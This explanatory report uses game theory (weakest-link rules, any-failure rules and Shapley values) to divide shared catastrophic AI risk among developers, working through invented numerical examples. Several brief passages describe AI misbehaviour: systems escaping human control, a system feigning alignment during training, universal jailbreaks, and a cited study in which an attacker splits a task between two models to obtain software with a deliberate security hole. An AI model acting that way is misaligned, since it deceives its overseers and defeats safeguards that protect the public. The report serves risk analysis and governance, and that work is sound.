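# Dividing shared AI safety risk among developers with weakest-link and cooperative game models

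## What it means to divide a shared risk among developers

Several companies build AI systems of similar power, and a large enough catastrophe at any one of them would harm everybody, including the other companies. A shared risk is the probability of such a harm when that probability depends on the choices of several developers. Dividing a shared risk means working out how much of it belongs to each developer. Lawyers and economists have long divided damages and costs among parties in this way. Many of their tools come from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

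Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already addresses this problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. The sentence dates from a February 2026 revision in which Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen. In November 2026 it postponed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), but a short delay at one company does not show that careless rivals now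 determine the danger.

Dividing a shared risk among developers means working out how much of it each one accounts for, which takes some care. In a weakest-link model, the least careful developer sets the level of risk for everyone, but the others still account for some of it. If the least careful developer closed, the next least careful would set the level instead, and the risk would fall without reaching zero.

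### Four questions behind one word

A claim such as "this developer has two thirds of the risk" may be about who caused the risk, who should pay for it, who could reduce it most cheaply, or what each developer will do.

Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, offers the richest material on causation. Its cases include several firms poisoning one river, or a surgeon worsening an injury that a driver caused. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, start from a case with two wrongdoers. In an example with invented figures, the first does damage of 60 and the second then aggravates it by 40. The first is also a cause of the later 40, because without the first there would have been nothing to aggravate. The balanced solution splits that 40 equally, so the shares are 80 and 20, rather than the 60 and 40 that would result from charging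 each only for his direct damage.

In other cases, the obvious test, which looks for the one indispensable cause, fails altogether. Suppose two firms each release enough poison to kill every fish in a river. The fish would have died even if only one firm had released poison, so under this test neither firm is responsible. Lawyers call this overdetermined causation, and *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez) uses game theory to measure what each party contributed to the harm. The problem matters for AI because two careless developers may each be able to cause the same catastrophe.

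An AI catastrophe differs from a poisoned river in that it has not happened yet. In their 2016 paper, Ferey and Dehez deliberately look back from a harm that has occurred. They cite the legal scholar Ben-Shahar for the contrast between retrospective causation, where the act was necessary for the harm, and prospective causation, where the act made the harm more likely. Only prospective causation can apply to a catastrophe that has not happened, so developers would be assigned shares of a probability rather than shares of a bill for damages. Research on groups of interacting agents has also moved in this direction. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual players where chance affects the outcome, whereas some earlier work assumed that it did not.

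Courts can base payment on causation, but they also have other things to consider. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, divide damage on two separate bases, causation and degree of misconduct. In the earlier example of 60 and 40, a judge who thinks the second wrongdoer behaved three times as badly as the first might assign him three quarters of the disputed 40 instead of half. The two then pay 70 and 30, although the facts about causation are the same. Courts also want victims to be paid. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, who must then recover the others' contributions. Under this rule, a rich developer could have to pay first for a risk that a poor one mostly created.

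The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability for accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider" under simple rules that do not depend on fault, as Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*. He aimed to reduce the combined cost of accidents, preventing them, spreading the losses and running the legal system. The cheapest avoider need not be the main cause. A developer that contributes a tenth of the risk may be able to remove its part for almost nothing, while the developer behind most of the risk faces a technical problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

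None of these answers is a forecast of what developers will do. A company told by a committee that it bears 70% of the responsibility has no particular reason to change course unless the figure comes with a fine, a law or a loss of customers. Ferey and Dehez openly acknowledge that they are more interested in a fair division than in the incentives it creates.

The four questions rarely have the same answer. They would only if the developer that caused most of the risk were also the most blameworthy, the cheapest to make safer and the most responsive to a charge. Anyone who publishes a share should therefore say which question it answers.

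### Games that predict and games that divide

The two branches of game theory are suited to different questions on that list. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defines non-cooperative game theory as dealing with parties who cannot make binding agreements. The analyst lists the players, the choices each can make, and what each gains or loses under every combination of choices, then looks for the combinations that would last.

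Suppose two developers each decide whether to buy a safety measure that costs 3, and each measure bought lowers both developers' expected losses by 2. A developer that buys pays 3 and saves itself only 2, whatever the other does, so neither buys. If both bought, each would pay 3 and save 4. The outcome in which neither buys is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. Anthropic uses this term for its own predicament.

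In cooperative game theory, the analyst works out what every possible group of players would produce by itself, and uses those amounts to divide what all of them produce together. The product is usually a profit in textbooks, but it is damage in the tort cases and risk here. Despite the theory's name, the developers need not cooperate or even speak to each other.

The Shapley value, the best-known rule of division, gives each player the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join. Lloyd Shapley first wanted to determine what a player may reasonably expect from playing a game. But he also required that the shares add up exactly to the total and that equal players receive equal amounts, which makes his value "more of a normative tool" (Dehez 2015, *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*). A Shapley share is thus one possible answer to the question of cause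 and, with further argument, to the question of payment. Predicting what the developers will do requires non-cooperative game theory.

### Coalitions, characteristic functions and baselines

Two hypothetical developers, X and Y, can illustrate the three concepts that cooperative games rest on. X alone would cause a catastrophe in 3% of years, and Y alone in 4%. When both operate, a catastrophe occurs in 6% of years rather than 7%, because in 1% of years each would cause one on its own, and those years are counted only once.

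A coalition is any subset of the developers, considered as if only its members contributed to the risk. The members need not have any agreement or contact with each other. The four possible coalitions of X and Y are nobody, X alone, Y alone, and both together. The characteristic function gives the risk of each coalition, here 0%, 3%, 4% and 6%, and defines the game completely. Dehez describes a coalition's value as what it can achieve "without the participation of the others", and the liability games of Ferey and Dehez use the damage that a group would have caused without the rest.

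For AI companies, the meaning of "without the others" depends on the baseline, which is the assumption about what the developers outside a coalition do. There are at least three candidates. The outsiders might not exist, they might exist and take due care, or they might leave the market and other firms might take over their customers, staff and computers. Software researchers also have to choose a baseline. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the joint behaviour of AI agents, defines the value of a coalition as the outcome when its members act as they have learned to act and all other agents follow a fixed baseline policy.

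The table below shows the results for the game of X and Y under each assumption. We assume that a careful developer would still pose a 0.5% risk, that these remaining risks add to the others, and that any replacement is exactly as risky as the firm it replaces.

| Developers who act as they do now | Outsiders do not exist | Outsiders take due care | Equally risky firms replace outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
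| Nobody | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| X only | 3% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Y only | 4% | 4.5% | 6% |
| X and Y | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The empty coalition counts as zero by convention, so the analyst subtracts the top row from the rows below it, and the bottom row then shows the amount to divide. If the outsiders do not exist, that amount is the full 6 percentage points. If they take due care, it is 5 points, because even careful developers would have created the other point of risk, for which nobody is at fault. If equally risky firms are ready to replace X and Y, nothing remains to divide, because neither developer's departure would change the risk, even though the world still faces a 6% chance of catastrophe every year.

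The choice of baseline can therefore matter more than the choice of formula, and it is partly a moral choice. A due-care baseline suits a discussion of fault. A replacement baseline suits a company asking whether its withdrawal would reduce the risk, but the assumption that a replacement would be just as dangerous is convenient for that company and needs evidence.

A developer's presence may also change how the others behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, the company he runs, was founded on the idea that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist, by building carefully and drawing rivals into better practices. In the small game, Y alone would then carry 8% instead of 4%, because it would have no careful rival to imitate. Adding X would lower the total by 2 points, even though X carries a 3% risk of its own. A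 characteristic function can easily represent this effect, but it is much harder to find out whether any real developer has it, and a company's own account of its influence is weak evidence.

### The running example

The rest of this report uses one example. Three developers build similar systems, and each has a yearly risk of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone: 1% for A, 2% for B and 6% for C. These figures are invented, and are small and round so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand. Each is the risk the developer would create under its present practices if it were the only one. For simplicity, the example assumes that the catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it and that no developer's presence makes another more or less careful.

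Three developers form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. If each coalition's risk is calculated as though the developers outside it did not exist, four of the characteristic function's eight values are already known: 0% for nobody, 1% for A, 2% for B and 6% for C. The values for the three pairs and for all three developers together are still missing, because the individual figures do not determine how the risks combine. They only set limits, so the total for all three must be between 6%, the largest single risk, and 9%, the sum.

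Giving C six ninths of the risk is one rule of division, and like any other it needs a reason. It also wouldn't settle where to spend money. Suppose a given sum could either cut B's risk from 2% to 1% or cut C's by a tenth of a percentage point. If the total risk equals the highest individual risk, which is C's, the money would lower the total only if it were spent on C, even though it would reduce B's own risk by ten times as much.

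The task therefore has an order:

1. Fix the baseline and choose a combination rule, the formula that turns the separate risks into one total. Then complete the eight entries.
2. Compute each developer's share with the Shapley value.
3. Compare the result with other divisions, including the simple one that charges each developer with the fall in total risk if it alone disappeared.
4. Work out what changes when each developer counts only the risk it adds to what its competitors already create.
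5. Replace the invented inputs with estimates, vary them, and see whether the shares hold.
6. Turn to non-cooperative games to predict how the developers will behave, first where the least careful one sets the risk and then where every one adds to it.
7. Bring in the cost of each improvement, and decide where scarce safety effort should go.

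## Deciding how the separate risks combine

A combination rule supplies the four values still missing from the characteristic function. The right rule depends on the kind of harm, and for some harms the total falls outside the limits of 6% and 9%.

### Three rules and their limits

Under the weakest-link rule, total safety equals the lowest individual safety. A avoids catastrophe in 99% of years, B in 98% and C in 94%, so the world avoids it in 94% of years and the total risk is 6%. For developers with risks p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

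R = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The any-failure rule fits when each developer can cause the catastrophe by itself, and a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The world then gets through a year only if every developer does, so the chances of safety multiply: 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.94 = 0.912. The total risk is the remaining 8.80%:

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The simple sum, R = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, gives 9%. If failures are independent, this is slightly too high, because it counts a year twice when two developers would each have caused a catastrophe. B and C would both fail in 0.12% of years (2% of 6%), A and C in 0.06%, and A and B in 0.02%, which together explain the sum's excess of 0.2 percentage points over the any-failure rule. The sum is a good approximation only when the risks are small. With risks of 10%, 20% and 60%, it gives 90%, while the any-failure rule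 gives 71%.

The full characteristic function under each rule, with outsiders treated as if they did not exist, is as follows.

| Coalition | Weakest-link rule | Any-failure rule | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| C | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| A and B | 2% | 2.98% | 3% |
| A and C | 6% | 6.94% | 7% |
| B and C | 6% | 7.88% | 8% |
| A, B and C | 6% | 8.80% | 9% |

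The chance of at least one failure always lies between the highest individual risk and the sum of the risks. If, over 1,000 years, C would cause a catastrophe in 60, B in 20 and A in 10, at least 60 years must be bad because C alone accounts for that many. The number is exactly 60 if all of A's and B's bad years are also bad years for C. It can't exceed 90, the total number of failures, and it reaches 90 only if no two developers fail in the same year. If the developers' failures are independent, the number is about 88, near the top of the range, because rare and unrelated events seldom coincide.

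The weakest-link total is therefore the lowest possible for a given set of individual risks. Anyone who uses that rule because they lack better information is making the most optimistic assumption possible about how the failures overlap.

### What makes failures overlap

Failures overlap completely when a single unknown fact decides all of them. Suppose any system of a certain type escapes control once its developer allows it more than some unknown level of independence. C allows its system the most independence, then B, then A. There is a 6% chance that the threshold lies below C's level, a 2% chance that it lies below B's and a 1% chance that it lies below A's. C has crossed the threshold whenever A or B has, so the total risk is C's 6%. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models rival developers facing such a threshold. A threshold like this can create risk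 every year only if developers keep moving to untested levels, because a year without catastrophe at a given level would show that level to be safe.

Partial overlap is more likely in practice, partly because developers make their systems safe in similar ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as intended) against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the techniques require few extra resources to add to current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, which include a system that pretends to be aligned during training and good behaviour that does not carry over to new situations. The comparison rests on argument rather than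 experiment, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

When several layers of safeguards protect one system, a catastrophe requires every layer to fail. Ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Correlation between the failures of one developer's layers therefore raises that developer's risk.

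Overlap between developers lowers the total risk, because one failure is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose A, B and C rely on the same technique, and each year there is a 0.8% chance that a hidden flaw in it causes a catastrophe at all three. The rest of each developer's risk is independent, and the individual risks are still 1%, 2% and 6%. The total falls from 8.80% to 7.32%, because more of the failures now happen in the same years. The total may not fall, however, if discovering the flaw also shows that the individual figures were too low.

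Some evidence suggests that AI models make mistakes together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agreed more when the models were accurate, or when they shared a developer or a basic design. These results make it hard to believe that models fail fully independently. But they come from wrong answers to ordinary questions, some given by models that are now old, so they don't show how far catastrophic failures would overlap.

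Outside events can also hit every developer at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, lists poisoned training data that reaches all developers, "universal jailbreaks" (tricks that defeat the safeguards of every model), and flaws in the communication protocols that nearly all AI agents use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), separately developed models may also share weaknesses because they appear to process information in similar ways.

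A common cause differs from a chain reaction, in which a failure at C sets off another at B. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that analysts distinguish the two. Once C has caused a catastrophe, a second one at B does not change the probability that at least one occurs, though it may make the damage far worse. An analyst who cares about the size of the harm has to use expected loss, which none of the three rules calculates. Expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its damage.

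### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The best guide to which rule suits which harm is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London. It examines the idea, found in several companies' safety frameworks, that a developer adds little risk by weakening its safeguards if a similar competitor already has weaker ones. This is correct under the weakest-link rule, where A could let its own risk rise from 1% to 6% and the total would stay at 6%. Under the any-failure rule, the same decision would raise the total from 8.80% to 13.4%.

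Misuse is the most promising case for the weakest-link rule. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, so strict safeguards elsewhere may achieve little. Williams and colleagues set three conditions for this reasoning:

- **Awareness.** Attackers must know which model is the riskiest. They may instead turn to a famous model that is less useful to them, in which case its safeguards still matter. The brief rates this condition questionable.
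- **Low switching costs.** Attackers must be able to move to the riskiest model with little trouble. A model that they have to run on their own computers may be harder to use than a commercial chatbot. This too is questionable, although the brief expects switching to be cheap in most cases.
- **No complementarities.** Attackers must gain nothing by using two models together. The brief considers this unlikely.

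Later evidence on biology partly supports the weakest-link rule. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 398 questions that models should refuse. Refusal rates ranged from 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the questions, so someone collecting answers would have gained little by using other models as well. A group of six models together answered 388, and adding more models did not increase that total.

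However, the match is less close than it looks, because the test measured only whether a model gave the requested content, not whether the answer was correct or would help anyone do harm. The least strict model may also be less capable, so a stricter and more knowledgeable one could still add to the danger. Pooling mattered more among stricter models. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together answered 9.3% more questions than GPT-5.5 alone.

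The ranking also shifts quickly. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test some weeks later on four leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15. An attacker's or regulator's knowledge of which model is weakest can therefore soon be out of date.

Accidents follow another pattern, because they depend on how many people use a system as well as on how careful its developer is. The examples in the GovAI brief are bad medical advice, damage to users' mental health and help with suicide attempts. If a second company relaxes its safeguards, more people are exposed and more come to harm. Most such harms fall on individuals, but the risk of a shared catastrophe also rises with the number of users if each one adds a chance of triggering it.

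Suppose C has 30 million users and A has 100 million, and each user of a system adds the same small chance of catastrophe. C's risk per user is then about twenty times A's. If A relaxed to C's standard, A's risk would rise from 1% to about 19%. This would be about three times C's risk because A has more than three times as many users. The total risk under the any-failure rule would reach 25%. A weakest-link analyst who looked only at standards of care would have expected no change.

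Williams and colleagues think the weakest-link rule is least likely to hold for loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. They write that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, two could double it. Adding the two risks gives 2%, and treating them as independent gives almost the same figure, 1.99%. They add that several escaped systems might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which could raise the risk above the sum. The threshold story leads to the opposite conclusion for the same kind of harm, so knowing that the harm is loss of control is not enough to choose the rule. The choice depends on whether the systems would fail for the same reason.

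AI systems may affect each other's safety before any of them escapes. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for watching groups of AI agents over long periods, warns that a model certified as safe in isolation may behave unsafely among models from other companies. If so, a developer's risk measured in isolation would be the wrong input for any of the three rules.

### Harms that need two models

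Some harms come from using different developers' models together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed how an attacker could divide a task between two models. A capable model with strong safeguards did the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker model with few safeguards did the easy but harmful part. In one test, the task was to write working software with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of attempts together, compared with about 3% or less for either alone.

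The gain depended on which models were paired. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, already succeeded in 24% of attempts on its own, and pairing it with Claude 3 Opus raised this to 50%. The results are limited because another AI model graded the outputs and the tasks were artificial. But the capable model did not have to produce anything harmful, so testing it alone would not have exposed the problem.

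Attackers outside the laboratory also use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly stopping groups that appeared to do so. The 2026 report of the same name adds the case of a Chinese influence operator and notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work. These reports show that the practice exists but don't measure how much harm it adds.

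To include such a harm, an analyst adds an entry for the pair. Suppose A's and C's models together make possible an attack that neither could support alone, with an independent yearly probability of 3%. The risk of the coalition of A and C rises from 6.94% to 9.7%, and the total for all three developers rises from 8.80% to 11.5%. Each figure now exceeds the sum of its members' individual risks. The earlier limits still hold for harms that a single developer can cause, but this attack is a fourth source of harm that requires both A's and C's models. Although A has the lowest individual risk, the attack it helps make possible is three times as likely as the harm it could cause alone.

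### Developers of unequal capability or reach

The three rules use only each developer's individual risk. That is enough if the risk figure already reflects how capable the system is and how many people it reaches, as the example assumes, but not if capability determines whose system counts toward the combined risk.

In a race where only the first successful system ever operates, the safety of the losers is irrelevant. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an influential 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which firms differ in capability, choose how much of their speed to give up for safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a recent working paper, also has firms divide their resources between safety and the speed that helps them to finish first. The total in such a race is an average of the individual risks, weighted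 by each developer's chance of winning:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1

If A wins with probability 20%, B with 30% and C with 50%, and each developer's risk figure now applies only if that developer wins, the total risk is 3.8%. This is below the weakest-link figure of 6% because half the time C's system never comes into use. The rule suits a contest with one winner, but not a market in which several companies sell similar systems.

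Systems might also restrain each other. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* models a group of AIs in which the others can shut down one that goes out of control, if they are capable enough. If they cannot combine their efforts, only the most capable AI can escape, so the risk of catastrophe is the risk that this one goes wrong. In the running example, the total would be 1% if A's system were the most capable and could always stop the other two, and 6% if C's were. If the AIs cooperate well, extra systems can reduce the danger, but the author expects this protection to weaken as the gap between the best system and the rest grows. The model leaves out the possibility that misbehaving AIs help each other.

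Economists have a more general formula for the ground between a sum and a weakest link. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, use it for goods that everybody enjoys and to which people contribute different amounts. A version for risks is:

R = (w₁p₁ᵏ + w₂p₂ᵏ + … + wₙpₙᵏ)^(1/k)

With every weight equal to 1, k = 1 gives the simple sum of 9%, k = 2 gives 6.4%, and the combined risk approaches the weakest-link figure of 6% as k grows. The weights can represent reach, as long as the individual risks do not already include it. The formula makes it easy to check how much a result depends on the choice of rule. But there is no obvious way to observe k, so a share that depends on a particular value of k deserves little trust.

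### Choosing a rule and noticing a wrong one

A useful test is to imagine that an exact copy of C enters the market. Under the weakest-link rule the total stays at 6%, because the copy fails only when C does. Under the any-failure rule it jumps from 8.80% to 14.3%. Most people who know the systems will find one of these answers much more plausible than the other, and can then ask what makes it so:

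1. Can one developer's system cause the harm, or does it take two? If it takes two, the pair needs its own entry.
2. Would the same flaw, attack or threshold bring down several developers in the same year? The more of the risk this explains, the closer the total is to the weakest-link figure.
3. Could an attacker who met a refusal at one developer get equally good help from another? If so, the weakest-link rule is a fair start for misuse.
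4. Does each additional user or running copy create another chance of disaster? If so, the risks accumulate, and the any-failure rule is the better start.
5. Will all the systems operate together, or only the first to succeed? A single winner calls for the weighted average.
6. Could one developer's system stop another's, or make it more dangerous? Either possibility can take the total outside the range from 6% to 9%.

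Near misses can show that developers chose the wrong rule for combining risks before a catastrophe occurs. Suppose B has a serious near miss in 20% of months and C in 30%. If these were independent, both developers would have one in about 6% of months. A recorded rate of 18% would suggest a common cause, and the any-failure total would then be too high. The weakest-link rule is in doubt if total incidents fall after B improves its safeguards while C changes nothing, or if investigators keep finding attackers who needed two models. Adding the risks together is a shortcut that works only when they are small, so a sum approaching 100% suggests that it no longer works.

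If two rules remain plausible, the analyst can give each a probability. An analyst who thinks full overlap and full independence are equally likely would put the total for A, B and C at 7.4%, halfway between 6% and 8.80%.

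## Computing each developer's share with the Shapley value

Once every coalition has a risk, an analyst can average what each developer adds, over every order in which the developers could arrive, to find its Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, the share of developer i is:

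φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out developer i. The term v(S) is that coalition's risk, v(S ∪ {i}) is its risk once i has joined, s is the number of developers in S, and n is the total number of developers. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. With three developers, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions containing one other developer, and 1/3 when S contains both others.

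### Six orders by hand

Three developers can arrive in six orders. Under the weakest-link rule, and assuming outsiders do not exist, the developers add the following percentage points of yearly risk in each order.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
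| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum | 2 | 5 | 29 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.83 | 4.83 |

C adds 6 points if it arrives first, 5 if only A is already there, and 4 if B is already there. A adds 1 point if it arrives first and nothing otherwise. The developers' average contributions add up to the full 6 points, and C accounts for 81% of that total.

Listing every order of arrival soon becomes impractical, because ten developers form 1,024 coalitions and can arrive in 3,628,800 orders. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues, 2021) uses the Shapley value to divide an investment portfolio's risk among its sources, and describes random sampling as the only method that works for every game. The weakest-link rule has a much quicker method, which comes from the problem of sharing airport costs.

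### The airport problem

When several airlines share a runway, it must be long enough for the largest plane, and it then serves the smaller ones at no extra cost. The cost of serving any group of airlines is therefore the cost of the longest runway that any member needs (Thomson, 2014, in the survey *Cost allocation and airport problems*). Replacing "cost" with "risk" gives the weakest-link rule. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) showed that a simple rule others had already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value in games of this form.

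The rule cuts the runway into segments, and the airlines that need a segment split its cost equally. For developers numbered from the least to the most risky, the share of developer i is:

φᵢ = p₁/n + (p₂ − p₁)/(n − 1) + … + (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)/(n − i + 1)

In the running example, all three developers carry at least 1 point of risk, so they split that point equally, at 0.33 each. Only B and C go above 1%, so they split the second point, at 0.5 each. Only C goes above 2%, so it takes the last 4 points. The shares are again 0.33, 0.83 and 4.83, but this calculation needs only the three risk figures, not a list of orders.

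Thomson remarks that people new to the runway problem often suggest this rule themselves, and that it has been used in practice for many years. This is some evidence that the rule seems fair for runways, where every airline wants what it pays for. No developer wants the risk, so applying the rule to AI risk needs a separate justification.

Counting years shows why. If the developers' failures overlap completely, then over 1,000 years A, B and C would each cause a catastrophe in the same 10 years, B and C in another 10, and C alone in 40. Splitting each of these years equally among the developers that would have caused a catastrophe in it gives A 3.3 years, B 8.3 and C 48.3, the same shares as before. A gets a share even though removing it would leave the number of catastrophic years unchanged, because its failure would have been enough by itself in 10 of them. The poisoned river is the same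 kind of case, and Ferey and Dehez use the Shapley value for such cases too.

### What the four axioms mean for risk

Shapley justified averaging by listing conditions that a fair division should meet, called axioms, and proving that only averaging meets them all. The usual modern list has four axioms.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total, which some familiar rules fail to ensure. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) describes two firms that pollute a river, where either firm alone would kill 70 fish and both together kill 100. If each firm pays only for the fish that would have lived without its own pollution, each pays for 30, and nobody pays for the other 40. Under the Shapley value, each firm pays for 50, the average of 70 and 30. The case for efficiency is clearer for a bill than for a probability, because shares of a probability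 can fall short of the total without leaving any victim unpaid. Efficiency matters when the shares determine what each developer pays toward a fixed total, such as an insurance premium or a common safety fund.

Under symmetry, two developers that add the same risk to every coalition they could join receive equal shares. A developer's name, nationality or reputation makes no difference unless it changes the risk.

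The null player axiom gives a zero share to a developer that adds nothing to any coalition. Under the weakest-link rule, A adds nothing to a coalition that contains B or C, but it is not a null player because it adds a point when it is alone.

If a risk has two separate parts, such as misuse and loss of control, additivity requires each developer's shares of the two parts to add up to its share of the whole. This assumes that the whole risk is the sum of its parts, which is exactly true for expected losses but only approximately true for the probabilities of two rare, independent harms.

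Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the same content in three axioms instead of four, because Shapley's version of efficiency already covered null players.

The weakest-link game shows why these conditions leave no choice. Cut the 6 points into the three layers of the runway calculation and treat each layer as a small game:

1. The lowest layer is worth 1 point to any coalition with at least one member. The three developers are interchangeable in it, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them a third of a point.
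2. The middle layer is worth 1 point to any coalition that contains B or C. A is a null player in it and gets nothing, while B and C get half a point each.
3. The top layer is worth 4 points to any coalition that contains C. A and B are null players in it, so C gets all 4.

Additivity then requires adding the layers, which gives shares of 0.33, 0.83 and 4.83. Any other division violates at least one of the four axioms. The proof for other games works the same way, because every characteristic function can be built by adding and subtracting simple games of this sort.

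### Shares when any developer can cause the catastrophe

Under the any-failure rule, the total is 8.80 points, and a developer that arrives late still adds nearly all of its own risk.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.98 | 5.82 |
| A, C, B | 1.00 | 1.86 | 5.94 |
| B, A, C | 0.98 | 2.00 | 5.82 |
| B, C, A | 0.92 | 2.00 | 5.88 |
| C, A, B | 0.94 | 1.86 | 6.00 |
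| C, B, A | 0.92 | 1.88 | 6.00 |
| Average | 0.96 | 1.93 | 5.91 |

Here too, a shortcut is to take each developer's own risk and subtract half of every overlap it takes part in. C overlaps with A in 0.06% of years and with B in 0.12%, so its share is 6 − 0.03 − 0.06, or 5.91. This omits a correction for years in which all three fail, which is too small to affect the second decimal place. Hagan and colleagues describe the same behaviour in finance, where the Shapley value splits a common risk equally between the two factors behind it.

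C's share rises from 4.83 points under the weakest-link rule to 5.91 when failures are independent, but its proportion of the total falls from 81% to 67%. The total rises by 2.80 points, and A and B together account for 1.72 of the increase. When failures overlap completely, C would also cause a catastrophe in any year when A or B would, so A and B always split the responsibility with C. When failures are independent and A or B causes a catastrophe, it is usually the only cause and bears full responsibility. Because failures then rarely overlap, the shares are close to the individual risks of 1, 2 and 6, and C's proportion is close to six ninths.

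Partial overlap gives results in between. In the earlier example, a hidden flaw in a common technique had a 0.8% chance each year of causing a catastrophe at all three developers, and the total risk was 7.32%. The Shapley shares are then 0.46, 1.43 and 5.43 percentage points, so C's share is 74% of the total. This percentage depends on how far the failures are assumed to coincide.

Harms that require two models can change the ranking. Including the attack that requires both A's and C's systems, which has a 3% yearly probability, raises the total risk to 11.5%. A and C split the additional risk, so A's share rises from 0.96 to 2.34 percentage points and C's rises to 7.29. B's share falls from 1.93 to 1.91, which puts it below A's.

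### How the baseline changes the answer

All these shares assume that developers outside a coalition do not exist. Suppose instead that they exist and take due care, which still leaves each with a 0.5% risk. Under the weakest-link rule, three careful developers would together create a risk of 0.5%, leaving 5.5 points of excess risk to divide. The runway method still works if it starts from 0.5% instead of zero. All three developers split the half point between 0.5% and 1% equally, B and C split the next point equally, and C takes the last 4 points. The shares are 0.17 points for A, 0.67 for B and 4.67 for C.

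Each developer's share has fallen by a sixth of a point, which halves A's share but barely changes C's. The change is larger under the any-failure rule, where careful developers would together create almost 1.5 points of risk.

| Combination rule | Outsiders | Points to divide | A | B | C | C's proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Do not exist | 6.00 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 4.83 | 81% |
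| Weakest-link | Take due care | 5.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 85% |
| Any-failure | Do not exist | 8.80 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 5.91 | 67% |
| Any-failure | Take due care | 7.31 | 0.48 | 1.44 | 5.39 | 74% |

Lawyers face the same choice. Lando and Schweizer retell a case in which due care requires a ten-foot wall around a cricket ground, but the owner builds a nine-foot one. A ball flies out well above ten feet and does damage. Without the cricket there would have been no damage, but a ten-foot wall would not have prevented it. Lando and Schweizer report a near-consensus among legal scholars that courts compare what happened with what would have happened under due care, so this owner owes nothing.

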